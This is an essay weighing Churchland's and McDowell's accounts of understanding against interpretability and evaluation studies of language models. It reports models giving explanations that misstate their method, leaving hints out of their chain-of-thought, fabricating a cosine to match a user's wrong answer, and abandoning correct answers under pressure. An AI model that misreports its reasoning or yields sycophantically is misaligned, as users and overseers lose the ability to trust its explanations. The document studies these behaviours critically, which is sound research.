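In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its outputs. They replaced parts of the network with a substitute whose units were easier to interpret, then changed features in the original network to test their findings.

The model added 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations. One estimated the rough size of the result, and the other worked out only its last digit, from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate narrows the result to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, because it is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

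When the researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but it differs from the one the researchers had found in the network, and nothing in the model's training required the two to match. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain them, but had to develop its own way of doing sums "in its head" because it was trained to produce the answers directly.

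The reply misreports how the model reached its answer, but it is a good justification of that answer. Anyone who doubted that 36 + 59 is 95 could use it to check. People also justify results by methods they didn't use to reach them. A woman who knows by heart that 7 × 8 = 56 can prove it by adding up seven eights, though she would not normally claim that she had just worked it out that way.

A follower of Brandom would therefore say that the model has done much of what we ask of someone who makes a claim about arithmetic. On McDowell's account the mistake is more serious, because the answer to "Why did you say 95?" should express what the speaker knew in saying it, and the model gave only what people generally say about sums.

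The case is also limited because the model gave its answer before its explanation, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the answer. When a model instead writes out its steps before answering, each token becomes part of the text it uses to calculate the next one. If it writes "carry the 1" and then adds the tens, the written step may well affect the result.

### Hints that go unmentioned

A model's written reasoning can still misrepresent how it reached its answer. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, a user asks the model for 5 × cos(23,423), rounded down to a whole number, and mentions having worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't easily calculate the cosine, and the researchers found that it worked backwards from the user's answer. Because 5 × 0.8 is 4, it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, then presented 4 as if it followed from that value. The cosine is about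 0.755, so the product is about 3.78 and the right answer is 3.

Researchers measure how often models leave what influenced them out of their explanations by adding a hint to a question and seeing whether the answer changes. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their accuracy on some sets of tasks fell by as much as 36%. Only one of 426 explanations for answers in line with this bias mentioned the pattern.

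In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without hints. Some hints were a user's opinion, and others were answers hidden in the data accompanying the question. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not just being brief.

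The rate depends a good deal on the test. James Chua and Owain Evans reported in the same year that R1 acknowledged such influences 59% of the time on their questions, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the extra training in reasoning. Later in 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used hints that took some work to decode, and the models almost always did the decoding in writing. Apparently a model can use a simple hint without writing about it but has to work through a complicated one in writing.

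A model that doesn't mention a hint may still have acted on a reason, because a hint can be a good reason. If a student sees that her professor favours option C, she has some evidence for C, and if she then invents a proof of C, she is concealing her reason. But the hint might instead affect the model without being its reason, as the thought of the rope affected the climber. To tell these cases apart, we would have to know whether the model gives a hint the weight it deserves, not just how often it mentions the hint. For example, it should stop following the professor's opinion once it learns that the professor guessed.

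### Planted thoughts

Researchers usually can't check a model's report about its own states, because they don't know which states it is in. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Lindsey addressed this problem by inducing the states himself. He recorded the activation pattern associated with a concept, added it to the model's activations in the middle of an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

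Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, detected and named the planted concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. It hardly ever reported noticing anything when nothing had been planted. In the successful trials, the model reported something unusual before writing anything about the concept, so it can't have inferred the thought from its own words, as someone might realise she is angry when she hears herself shout. But a failure rate of about 80% is high, and planting a pattern puts the model in a condition that never occurs in ordinary use.

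Another of Lindsey's tests bears more directly on reasons. He put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's answer as if the model had written it, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. When he also inserted the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes made up an explanation for it. So the model's judgement about what it had meant depended partly on its earlier internal states, not only on the text.

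Followers of McDowell would not be much impressed by successful detection, because a thermometer with a second thermometer inside it also registers one of its own states. On McDowell's account, a person knows why she caught the frisbee without observing the state that caused her to catch it. The test with the word "bread" is somewhat closer to what he has in mind, since it checks whether the speaker recognises an utterance as her own. But it was easy to induce this recognition in the model artificially.

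A study by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, also from 2025, is more favourable to the models. The researchers trained GPT-4o to choose between things such as flats, loans and holidays according to randomly chosen weights. For flats, for instance, natural light might count twice as much as quiet. The training consisted only of choices and never mentioned the weights. When the researchers then asked the model how much each feature mattered to it, its answers matched the real weights fairly well. Training the model to give such reports made them more accurate, even for kinds of choice that this training had not covered.

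Common opinion about flats can't explain the model's reports of how much weight it gave each feature, because those weights were random. The model therefore had some access to what influenced its choices. But reporting that light counts for twice as much as quiet is different from asking whether it should count for that much.

These tests all used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better or worse. The addition case and the study of random weights already support different conclusions, so it would be a mistake to generalize about whether language models can report why they answer as they do.

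### Keeping to a claim

Brandom holds that a speaker is still committed to her claim even if she can't say what caused it. In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau argues that the debate over grounding should consider commitment and accountability as well as reference, because a model's words may refer to the right things while its claims are false or keep changing.

One way to test whether a model acts on reasons is to object to a correct answer without giving a reason. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues responded to several models' answers with remarks such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In a similar experiment that year by Philippe Laban and colleagues, models changed their answers 46% of the time on average and became less accurate as a result.

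Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. If somebody objects to every answer, the objections carry no information, and the model should keep all its answers. If it switches half of them at random, it keeps 40 right answers and corrects 10 wrong ones, so its score falls to 50.

But suppose the person knows the subject, and objects to 18 of the 20 wrong answers and only 8 of the 80 right ones. Then 18 of the 26 answers she objects to are wrong, or about 69%, and the model would do well to switch whenever she objects. In ordinary conversation, people probably ask "Are you sure?" more often when something is wrong, so giving way can be a response to weak evidence, though the models of 2023 gave that evidence far too much weight. A model fails to respond to reasons when it gives way just as readily to someone who is obviously guessing, or when it gives way even though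 it can prove its answer.

Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues looked at this more closely in 2025. A model chose between two answers, received advice from another source, was told how accurate that source was, and then chose again. The researchers sometimes showed the model its first answer before the second choice and sometimes hid it. Models were much less likely to change their minds when they could see the answer, but this effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the same answer to a different model. The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. Giving an answer therefore has some effect on what a model does next, which is part of what a commitment involves. But a commitment should also make the speaker look for grounds, and having already given an answer doesn't make it more likely to be right.

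Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, examines a Claude Sonnet model's answer to the question of whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad treats the answer as a set of commitments and tests it by forcing the discussion into more moral terms and by stipulating a finding that conflicts with one of the answer's optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it did not clearly take back what it had said. Muhammad concludes that such explanations are tools within our space of reasons but not yet unambiguous participants in it.

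A single answer is weak evidence for any general claim about models. But the test is a good one, because it distinguishes withdrawing a claim from merely saying something different, which the earlier experiments did not. To withdraw a claim, a speaker has to treat it as her own and treat the new finding as counting against both the claim and whatever she had based on it.

### People who misstate their reasons

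People also give false explanations of what they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a survey in which 52 shoppers compared four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers preferred the ones further to the right. From left to right, the pairs were chosen by 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of shoppers. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost everyone denied that it had influenced them.

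In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words and later had to name a detergent. Those who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide. They tended to explain that it was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases explain their choices by applying common beliefs about what usually makes someone choose a thing, not by looking inward. An observer who knew nothing of the experiment would have offered the same explanation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest something very similar about the model's claim that it carried the 1.

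The test with the word "bread" also has a human counterpart. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap in only about a quarter of these trials. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to earrings that only the woman they had rejected was wearing.

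People also sometimes give up a claim under unfounded pressure. In the 1950s Solomon Asch had people compare the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of the participants' answers followed the actors', although people who did the task alone almost never made a mistake.

If a false explanation showed that a speaker was outside the space of reasons, most of these people would be outside it too. We can't directly compare how often people and models give false explanations, because psychologists and AI researchers both design their experiments to produce such mistakes. Both people and models make fewer of them when a task requires explicit steps. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people who think aloud while solving a problem usually report reliably the steps they attend to, but that their later explanations of why they did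 something are less reliable. METR found much the same in models given hints that they had to decode in writing.

These findings also challenge McDowell's view that people normally know why they act, because the shoppers' answers sounded as natural as anyone else's but were wrong. He could reply, correctly, that the position of the stockings caused the choice without being one of the shopper's reasons, but the reasons she gave, such as a finer knit, can't have made the difference between identical pairs. A better reply is that mistakes about one's reasons make sense only for someone who usually gets them right, as an illusion makes sense only for someone who can see. A woman who takes an umbrella because she has heard the forecast is seldom wrong about why. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people's reports are often correct when the real cause is also the plausible one.

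That reply defends McDowell's account of people but makes it harder to use against models. If he allows that people generally know their reasons despite many exceptions, he can't rule out the same for a model because a few experiments found its reports false. He would have to show that its true reports are true for the wrong sort of reason. The explanation about carrying looks like such a case, since the model would presumably have given it whatever method it had used, but the reports about the random weights don't.

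A 1998 study of children suggests a more useful comparison. Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave second graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5, which can be solved without arithmetic by noticing that the fives cancel. Most of the children went through a stage when they answered too quickly to have added and subtracted, but said they had done both. Like the model, they described the method from school while using another one. Within a few more problems, most noticed the shortcut and could describe it. A child who has noticed it can also ask whether it works for 18 + 5 − 4, and find that it doesn't.

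## What each view requires before a machine counts as understanding

Churchland and McDowell would probably agree that a child who sees why 18 + 5 − 5 is 18 understands something about subtraction, but for different reasons. Although neither seems to have published a list of conditions for machine understanding, each theory implies one, and a machine could do well on one list and badly on the other.

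### An app and a forager

Suppose a company sells an app that identifies mushrooms from photographs. On Churchland's theory, the app understands mushrooms to the extent that it meets these conditions:

- It has an accurate map, so distances in its activation space match real similarities between mushrooms.
- It completes partial inputs. If leaves hide half the cap, its activation still settles near the pattern for the whole mushroom.
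- It generalises to specimens that it did not meet in training.
- It uses the map. If researchers move its activation from the region for one species to the region for another, its answer changes to match.

All of these are matters of degree, so there is no point at which understanding begins. A network can also do well on one and badly on another. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) mentions a network that learned from taxi routes and predicted new routes well, although the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. Churchland could say that it generalised with a poor map, and he would expect it to fail when conditions changed, such as when a road closed.

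Now suppose a forager picks an orange mushroom and judges that it is a chanterelle. She turns it over, sees thin, blade-like gills where a chanterelle has blunt ridges, and changes her mind. McDowell would count her as understanding because she meets conditions of a different kind:

- Her judgement is open to revision by her own lights. She withdraws it because she sees that it doesn't stand up, and nobody has to retrain her.
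- She recognises reasons as reasons. She takes the gills to count against a chanterelle, and she can ask whether they should.
- She experiences the world as bearing on what to think. When she turns the mushroom over, she sees something that can prove her wrong.

The app may also change its answer if it receives a second photograph, taken from below. This would satisfy Churchland if the new answer came from a better position on an accurate map. McDowell would ask whether the photograph gave the app a reason or merely another input. People can be better or worse at weighing reasons, but he thinks being able to weigh them at all is a difference in kind.

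### Why a score is not enough for McDowell

Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements, and EQUATION calculates half of *g* times the square of the time, where *g* is about 9.8. On a test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. But if the table has entries only for whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 6.25 ≈ 30.6 metres.

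Someone who thinks understanding is just a matter of the score will prefer LOOK-UP. Churchland would prefer EQUATION, since its structure matches the way distance depends on time. McDowell would say neither program understands falling objects, because neither can ask whether it was right to ignore air resistance.

McDowell thinks no list of requirements captures what it is to be rational. A benchmark is a standard list of test questions, so on his view making it longer wouldn't be enough to establish understanding. Someone who understands a subject can also criticise the test itself, perhaps by showing that an official answer is wrong, but their answer would still be scored as a mistake.

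McDowell holds that we can know our neighbours think, which would be impossible if no evidence could settle whether something understands. In *Criteria, Defeasibility, and Knowledge* (1982), he argued that we can often see that somebody is in pain. People sometimes pretend, but it doesn't follow that when the pain is real we see only behaviour and have to guess the rest. By the same reasoning, long acquaintance with a machine could let us know that it responds to reasons. We would notice whether, after it withdrew a claim, it also gave up whatever depended on that claim and acted differently.

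A language model learned from text in which people object, concede and change their minds, so we would expect it to produce such words whether or not it recognised any reasons. Evidence about its mechanism can help, even if McDowell counts the mechanism only as something that enables understanding. If a model writes "I withdraw that" and nothing in its later processing or behaviour depends on the withdrawal, it has not withdrawn anything. Evidence that its behaviour does depend on the withdrawal would support the claim that it has withdrawn something, but would not prove it.

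McDowell also has no good argument for excluding machines in principle. He denies that understanding consists in having a certain mechanism, so he can't object that the mechanism is made of silicon. He does require a second nature, meaning habits acquired through training, and a language model acquires habits that way. But he allows that even a trained dog has a second nature, so for understanding, the habits have to include assessing reasons.

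On a stricter reading, a second nature must also reshape how an animal perceives and wants things. This would exclude a model with no senses or needs, but it would not obviously exclude a robot that perceives, can be harmed, and grows up among people who correct it and listen to its answers.

Suppose engineers raise such a robot for twenty years and then copy its memory into a second robot that has never met anyone. The copy can answer every objection the original can. If an upbringing is part of what it is to have reasons, the copy has no reasons. But an upbringing may be only the usual way to acquire the ability to respond to reasons, in which case the copy has that ability too. The second view seems better to me, because McDowell introduced upbringing to explain how people come to respond to reasons. It implies that he should exclude a machine only if it lacks the ability.

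### Three recent accounts

Chen and colleagues propose that we ask whether a particular system understands a particular thing, and that we say which account of understanding we are using. They do not choose a theory of understanding themselves. A model-based account defines understanding by what is inside the system, such as a map of the subject, while an ability-based account defines it by what the system can do. Either account can add a requirement about the system's history or subjective experience.

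Churchland's conditions combine the two main accounts, but McDowell's are harder to place. He requires the ability to assess reasons, but doesn't think any pattern of performance amounts to that ability. He also requires experience, by which he means being open to facts, which is more than having a feeling. The framework helps people avoid arguing at cross purposes, but it doesn't separately address whether a system holds itself to a standard.

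Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) adopts criteria much closer to Churchland's. A system has "systematic understanding" of a property if it has an adequate internal model of real regularities, stable principles connect that model to what it represents, and the model supports reliable predictions. Following Dennett, Freeborn counts a regularity as real if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance. The regularity in how objects fall easily qualifies, since a one-line formula can replace any number of measurements.

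Freeborn thinks that many networks have this kind of understanding but that it is "fractured". Many networks approximate a curve by joining straight pieces, and a small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a network has to learn to square numbers and has learned these two pieces:

- Between 0 and 1, the answer is *x*.
- From 1 upwards, the answer is 3*x* − 2.

For the square of 1.5, the network gives 2.5, close to the right answer of 2.25. For the square of 4, it gives 10 instead of 16. The network is roughly right within the range it was trained on, but it has no single principle that carries over to larger numbers. This would explain why networks can do well on one question and fail badly on the next.

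Freeborn offers his definition as a proposal, not as an analysis of the ordinary word, so a follower of McDowell could accept all his findings and say that they concern something else. In *On Travelling Concepts*, Stokhof (2025) similarly asks who has the authority to prescribe the better concepts that philosophers design, and how others are to be persuaded to adopt them. Freeborn also leaves language models for later. He thinks we must first ask whether they understand language, and then whether this gives them any understanding of the world.

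Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz address language models directly in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They compare what researchers have found inside the models to three kinds of human understanding:

- Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing. The feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures is a good example.
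- Factual understanding connects things with one another, as when a model links the Eiffel Tower with Paris, and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding replaces many stored facts with one compact method.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found a clear case of a compact method in a small transformer they had trained to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. At first it memorised its training sums and failed on the others, but after much more training it got those right too. It had learned to treat numbers as angles. On an ordinary clock, 8 is 240 degrees and 7 is 210. Together they make 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90, so the answer is 3.

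Beckmann and Queloz's criteria are model-based, and Churchland could adopt all of them. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that a model may use several mechanisms for one task, as with 36 + 59, so a network can have a principled method and still not rely on it. None of their three kinds of understanding requires the model to assess whether its method is a good one.

### Old words in new combinations

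One family of tests concerns systematicity, which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks could not explain. Lake and Baroni's experiment of 2023 used invented languages in which some words stand for coloured discs and others are instructions. With English words in place of the invented ones, the main test used these rules:

- "Blue thrice" means three blue discs.
- "Red surround blue" means red, blue, red.
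- "Red after blue" means blue, red.

The network saw one colour word only by itself, then had to interpret it in combination with the instructions. People could do this task without special training, but the network had practised on many similar languages.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the same network on 100 new strings of words, using every possible assignment of words to colours. It was always right on 51, sometimes right on 24, and never right on 25. It often failed on "red surround blue after blue thrice", where blue is the colour it had seen only by itself. The right answer is three blue discs followed by red, blue, red. It gave this answer in 46% of cases, or 64% when the researchers shuffled the order of the examples.

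The network correctly answered "blue surround blue after blue thrice", a very similar string from the original experiment. But the answer is six blue discs, so a network that put the discs in the wrong order would still be scored as correct.

Other failures are more revealing. The network's success on the difficult string depended on which colour it had to combine for the first time, ranging from 16% for yellow to 62% for green. It could learn to repeat a disc two to eight times, as in its training, but not nine times or just once. When the researchers retrained it without any rules of length four, it could not reliably handle rules of that length. They did not give their new tests to people, who might also make some mistakes, but it would be very surprising if people made these.

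On Churchland's criteria, the network has some understanding of the rules but generalises poorly. The result doesn't show that all networks must fail. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also finds failures in Lake and Baroni's network, and notes that one successful network would not have refuted Fodor and Pylyshyn. Tests like these show only whether a network behaves systematically, which *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes from whether its representations are systematic.

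It is hard to say how the best models of 2026 would do. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite only an old result from Lake and Baroni, who found that GPT-4 got 58% right on their task. Many current systems also combine a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its text and runs its tools. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) makes its claim about harnesses, and a harness's success would not show that the model could do the same alone. For this reason, Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained model from a model with such resources.

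Queloz argued in 2025 that a system that recombines words perfectly still faces what he calls the hard systematicity challenge. The challenge is to make a body of thought consistent, coherent and comprehensive, and to base it on few principles. A chatbot could understand every new sentence about tenancy law and still give two tenants contradictory advice. This challenge is closer to McDowell's concerns, because McDowell thinks a person with concepts has a standing obligation to examine how her beliefs fit together. But a program could remove contradictions from a database, making it more consistent, without recognising any obligation.

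### Defining a concept and using it

If a student can explain what a haiku is, her teacher will usually assume that she can recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this kind of inference depends on the ways people misunderstand concepts. Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways: they think that the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or that any three-line poem will do. A single question about the syllable pattern would detect both mistakes. If a model can go wrong in hundreds of other ways, a correct answer is much weaker evidence that it understands haikus. The paper calls questions that are enough to test people's understanding "keystones". A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystones correctly but still gets the concept wrong elsewhere.

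Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to use it. In a separate test of incoherence, models produced either an example of a concept or a deliberate non-example, and later had to classify what they had produced as one or the other.

The published rates for recognising examples and for incoherence are twice the actual error rates, so that 1 corresponds to guessing. Without this doubling, the results are:

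| Task | Wrong or inconsistent, all models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether something is an example | 27.5% | 26.5% |
| Producing an example | 40% | 38% |
| Changing something so that it is or isn't an example | 40% | 35% |
| Judging its own example consistently (nine models) | 11% | 32% |

*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look worse and that people also fail to apply things they can define. The second objection is more important because Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people make mistakes on the same tasks, although they give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. Their results therefore show that a correct definition is weak evidence of correct use in these models, but not that the gap is unique to machines.

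A model can give consistent answers and still be wrong. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave contradictory answers about its own examples in only 2% of cases, compared with 6.5% for DeepSeek-V3. But when it had to change an example, R1 was wrong 52% of the time, compared with 36% for V3.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The nearest results from 2026 concern related questions:

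- *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that six models were much better at finding mistakes in definitions than at accepting correct definitions. It attributes this to superficial knowledge of how terms are related, although a general tendency to find fault could have a similar effect.
- *KLEAR* (2026) describes a set of questions in Korean that keeps the required knowledge the same while varying how hard it is to apply. This makes it easier to tell a model that lacks a rule from one that misapplies it.

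*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) suggests that when a model correctly explains how to compare two decimals and then gets the comparison wrong, this is because it learned explaining and calculating as separate skills with nothing to connect them. This fits what Beckmann and Queloz say about parallel mechanisms. It also means we should ask which of a model's abilities use the same map.

### Two verdicts on GPT-4o

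In an example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in this scheme, it supplied a word that did not rhyme, but it recognised that the words did not rhyme when asked about the result.

Churchland could say that GPT-4o partly understands rhyme. It can state the pattern and detect a failure, and its overall results are far from random guessing, so it probably has some useful map of these concepts. But the map doesn't reliably guide its writing, even when it fills the gap in a poem, which is a kind of completion. Outsiders can't check his condition about causal use, because OpenAI has not published the model's weights. On this view, the question of whether it *really* understands rhyme has no further answer.

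McDowell would first want to know whether the poem was in any meaningful sense the model's own attempt. A student who made the same mistake would cross out the word as soon as she noticed, and we would say she understood rhyme but had slipped. GPT-4o noticed only when someone asked, but this is weak evidence against it because nobody had given it a chance to revise the poem. In a fairer test, researchers would leave the poem in the conversation, ask for something else, and see whether the model came back to correct the line. They could then replace the rule with an unusual one, such as rhymes that work only in a Scottish accent, and ask whether the poem still needed correcting.

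Churchland and McDowell would both learn something from this experiment, though only Churchland could turn the result into a score. If GPT-4o passed, McDowell would have more reason to take its corrections seriously, but he could still deny that it heard the failed rhyme as a person does. If it failed, Churchland would lower his estimate, and McDowell would have reason to deny that the model responds to reasons about rhyme.

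### What depends on the verdict

The most immediate question for someone using a chatbot is whether to believe it. When a job applicant explains a concept well, the interviewer has some reason to trust her with a real case. The results on potemkin understanding suggest that this inference was unsafe with the models tested. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about GPT-4's high score on the American bar exam. A law graduate's high score is evidence of abilities that the exam doesn't measure directly, but a model's may not be.

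A machine can be worth believing even if it doesn't meet McDowell's conditions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Yildirim and Paul's notion of "instrumental knowledge", which consists of statistical connections that allow useful predictions. If an app has identified thousands of local mushrooms correctly, a forager can rely on it for mushrooms like those, as she relies on a thermometer. Understanding in Churchland's sense matters when she takes the app to another country, because an accurate map is more likely to be useful there than a list of memorised cases.

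McDowell's conditions matter when we want to take somebody's word for something. A passer-by who gives a tourist directions vouches for their accuracy, and should correct herself if she realises she was wrong. If a chatbot can't take responsibility for its answers in this way, the user can rely only on its track record, and must find out for herself whether that record applies to her question.

Responsibility for a machine's false claims depends less on whether the machine understands them. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of Jake Moffatt, who had been wrongly told by Air Canada's chatbot that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his flight. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate him. It didn't need a theory of understanding to decide this, because the airline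 was responsible for what appeared on its website, including the chatbot's answers. Even a chatbot that understood the fare rules could not have paid Moffatt back. A machine that met McDowell's conditions might share the blame for a false claim, but its owners would still be responsible, just as an employer may have to answer for an employee who knew better.

Deciding whether a machine understands also doesn't settle how we should treat it. A newborn baby understands almost nothing, and a dog can't assess reasons, but it is wrong to torment either because they can suffer. A machine could have an excellent map of mushrooms and feel nothing. McDowell's kind of understanding may matter more morally, since somebody who can assess reasons seems entitled to be given them and not simply manipulated. But that entitlement doesn't show whether the machine can be hurt.

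Chen and colleagues mention one case in which the two questions may be connected. Some philosophers think that understanding another person's grief requires being able to feel what grief is like. If they are right, a machine that understood grief would have feelings, and we would have to take them into account whether or not it understood anything else.
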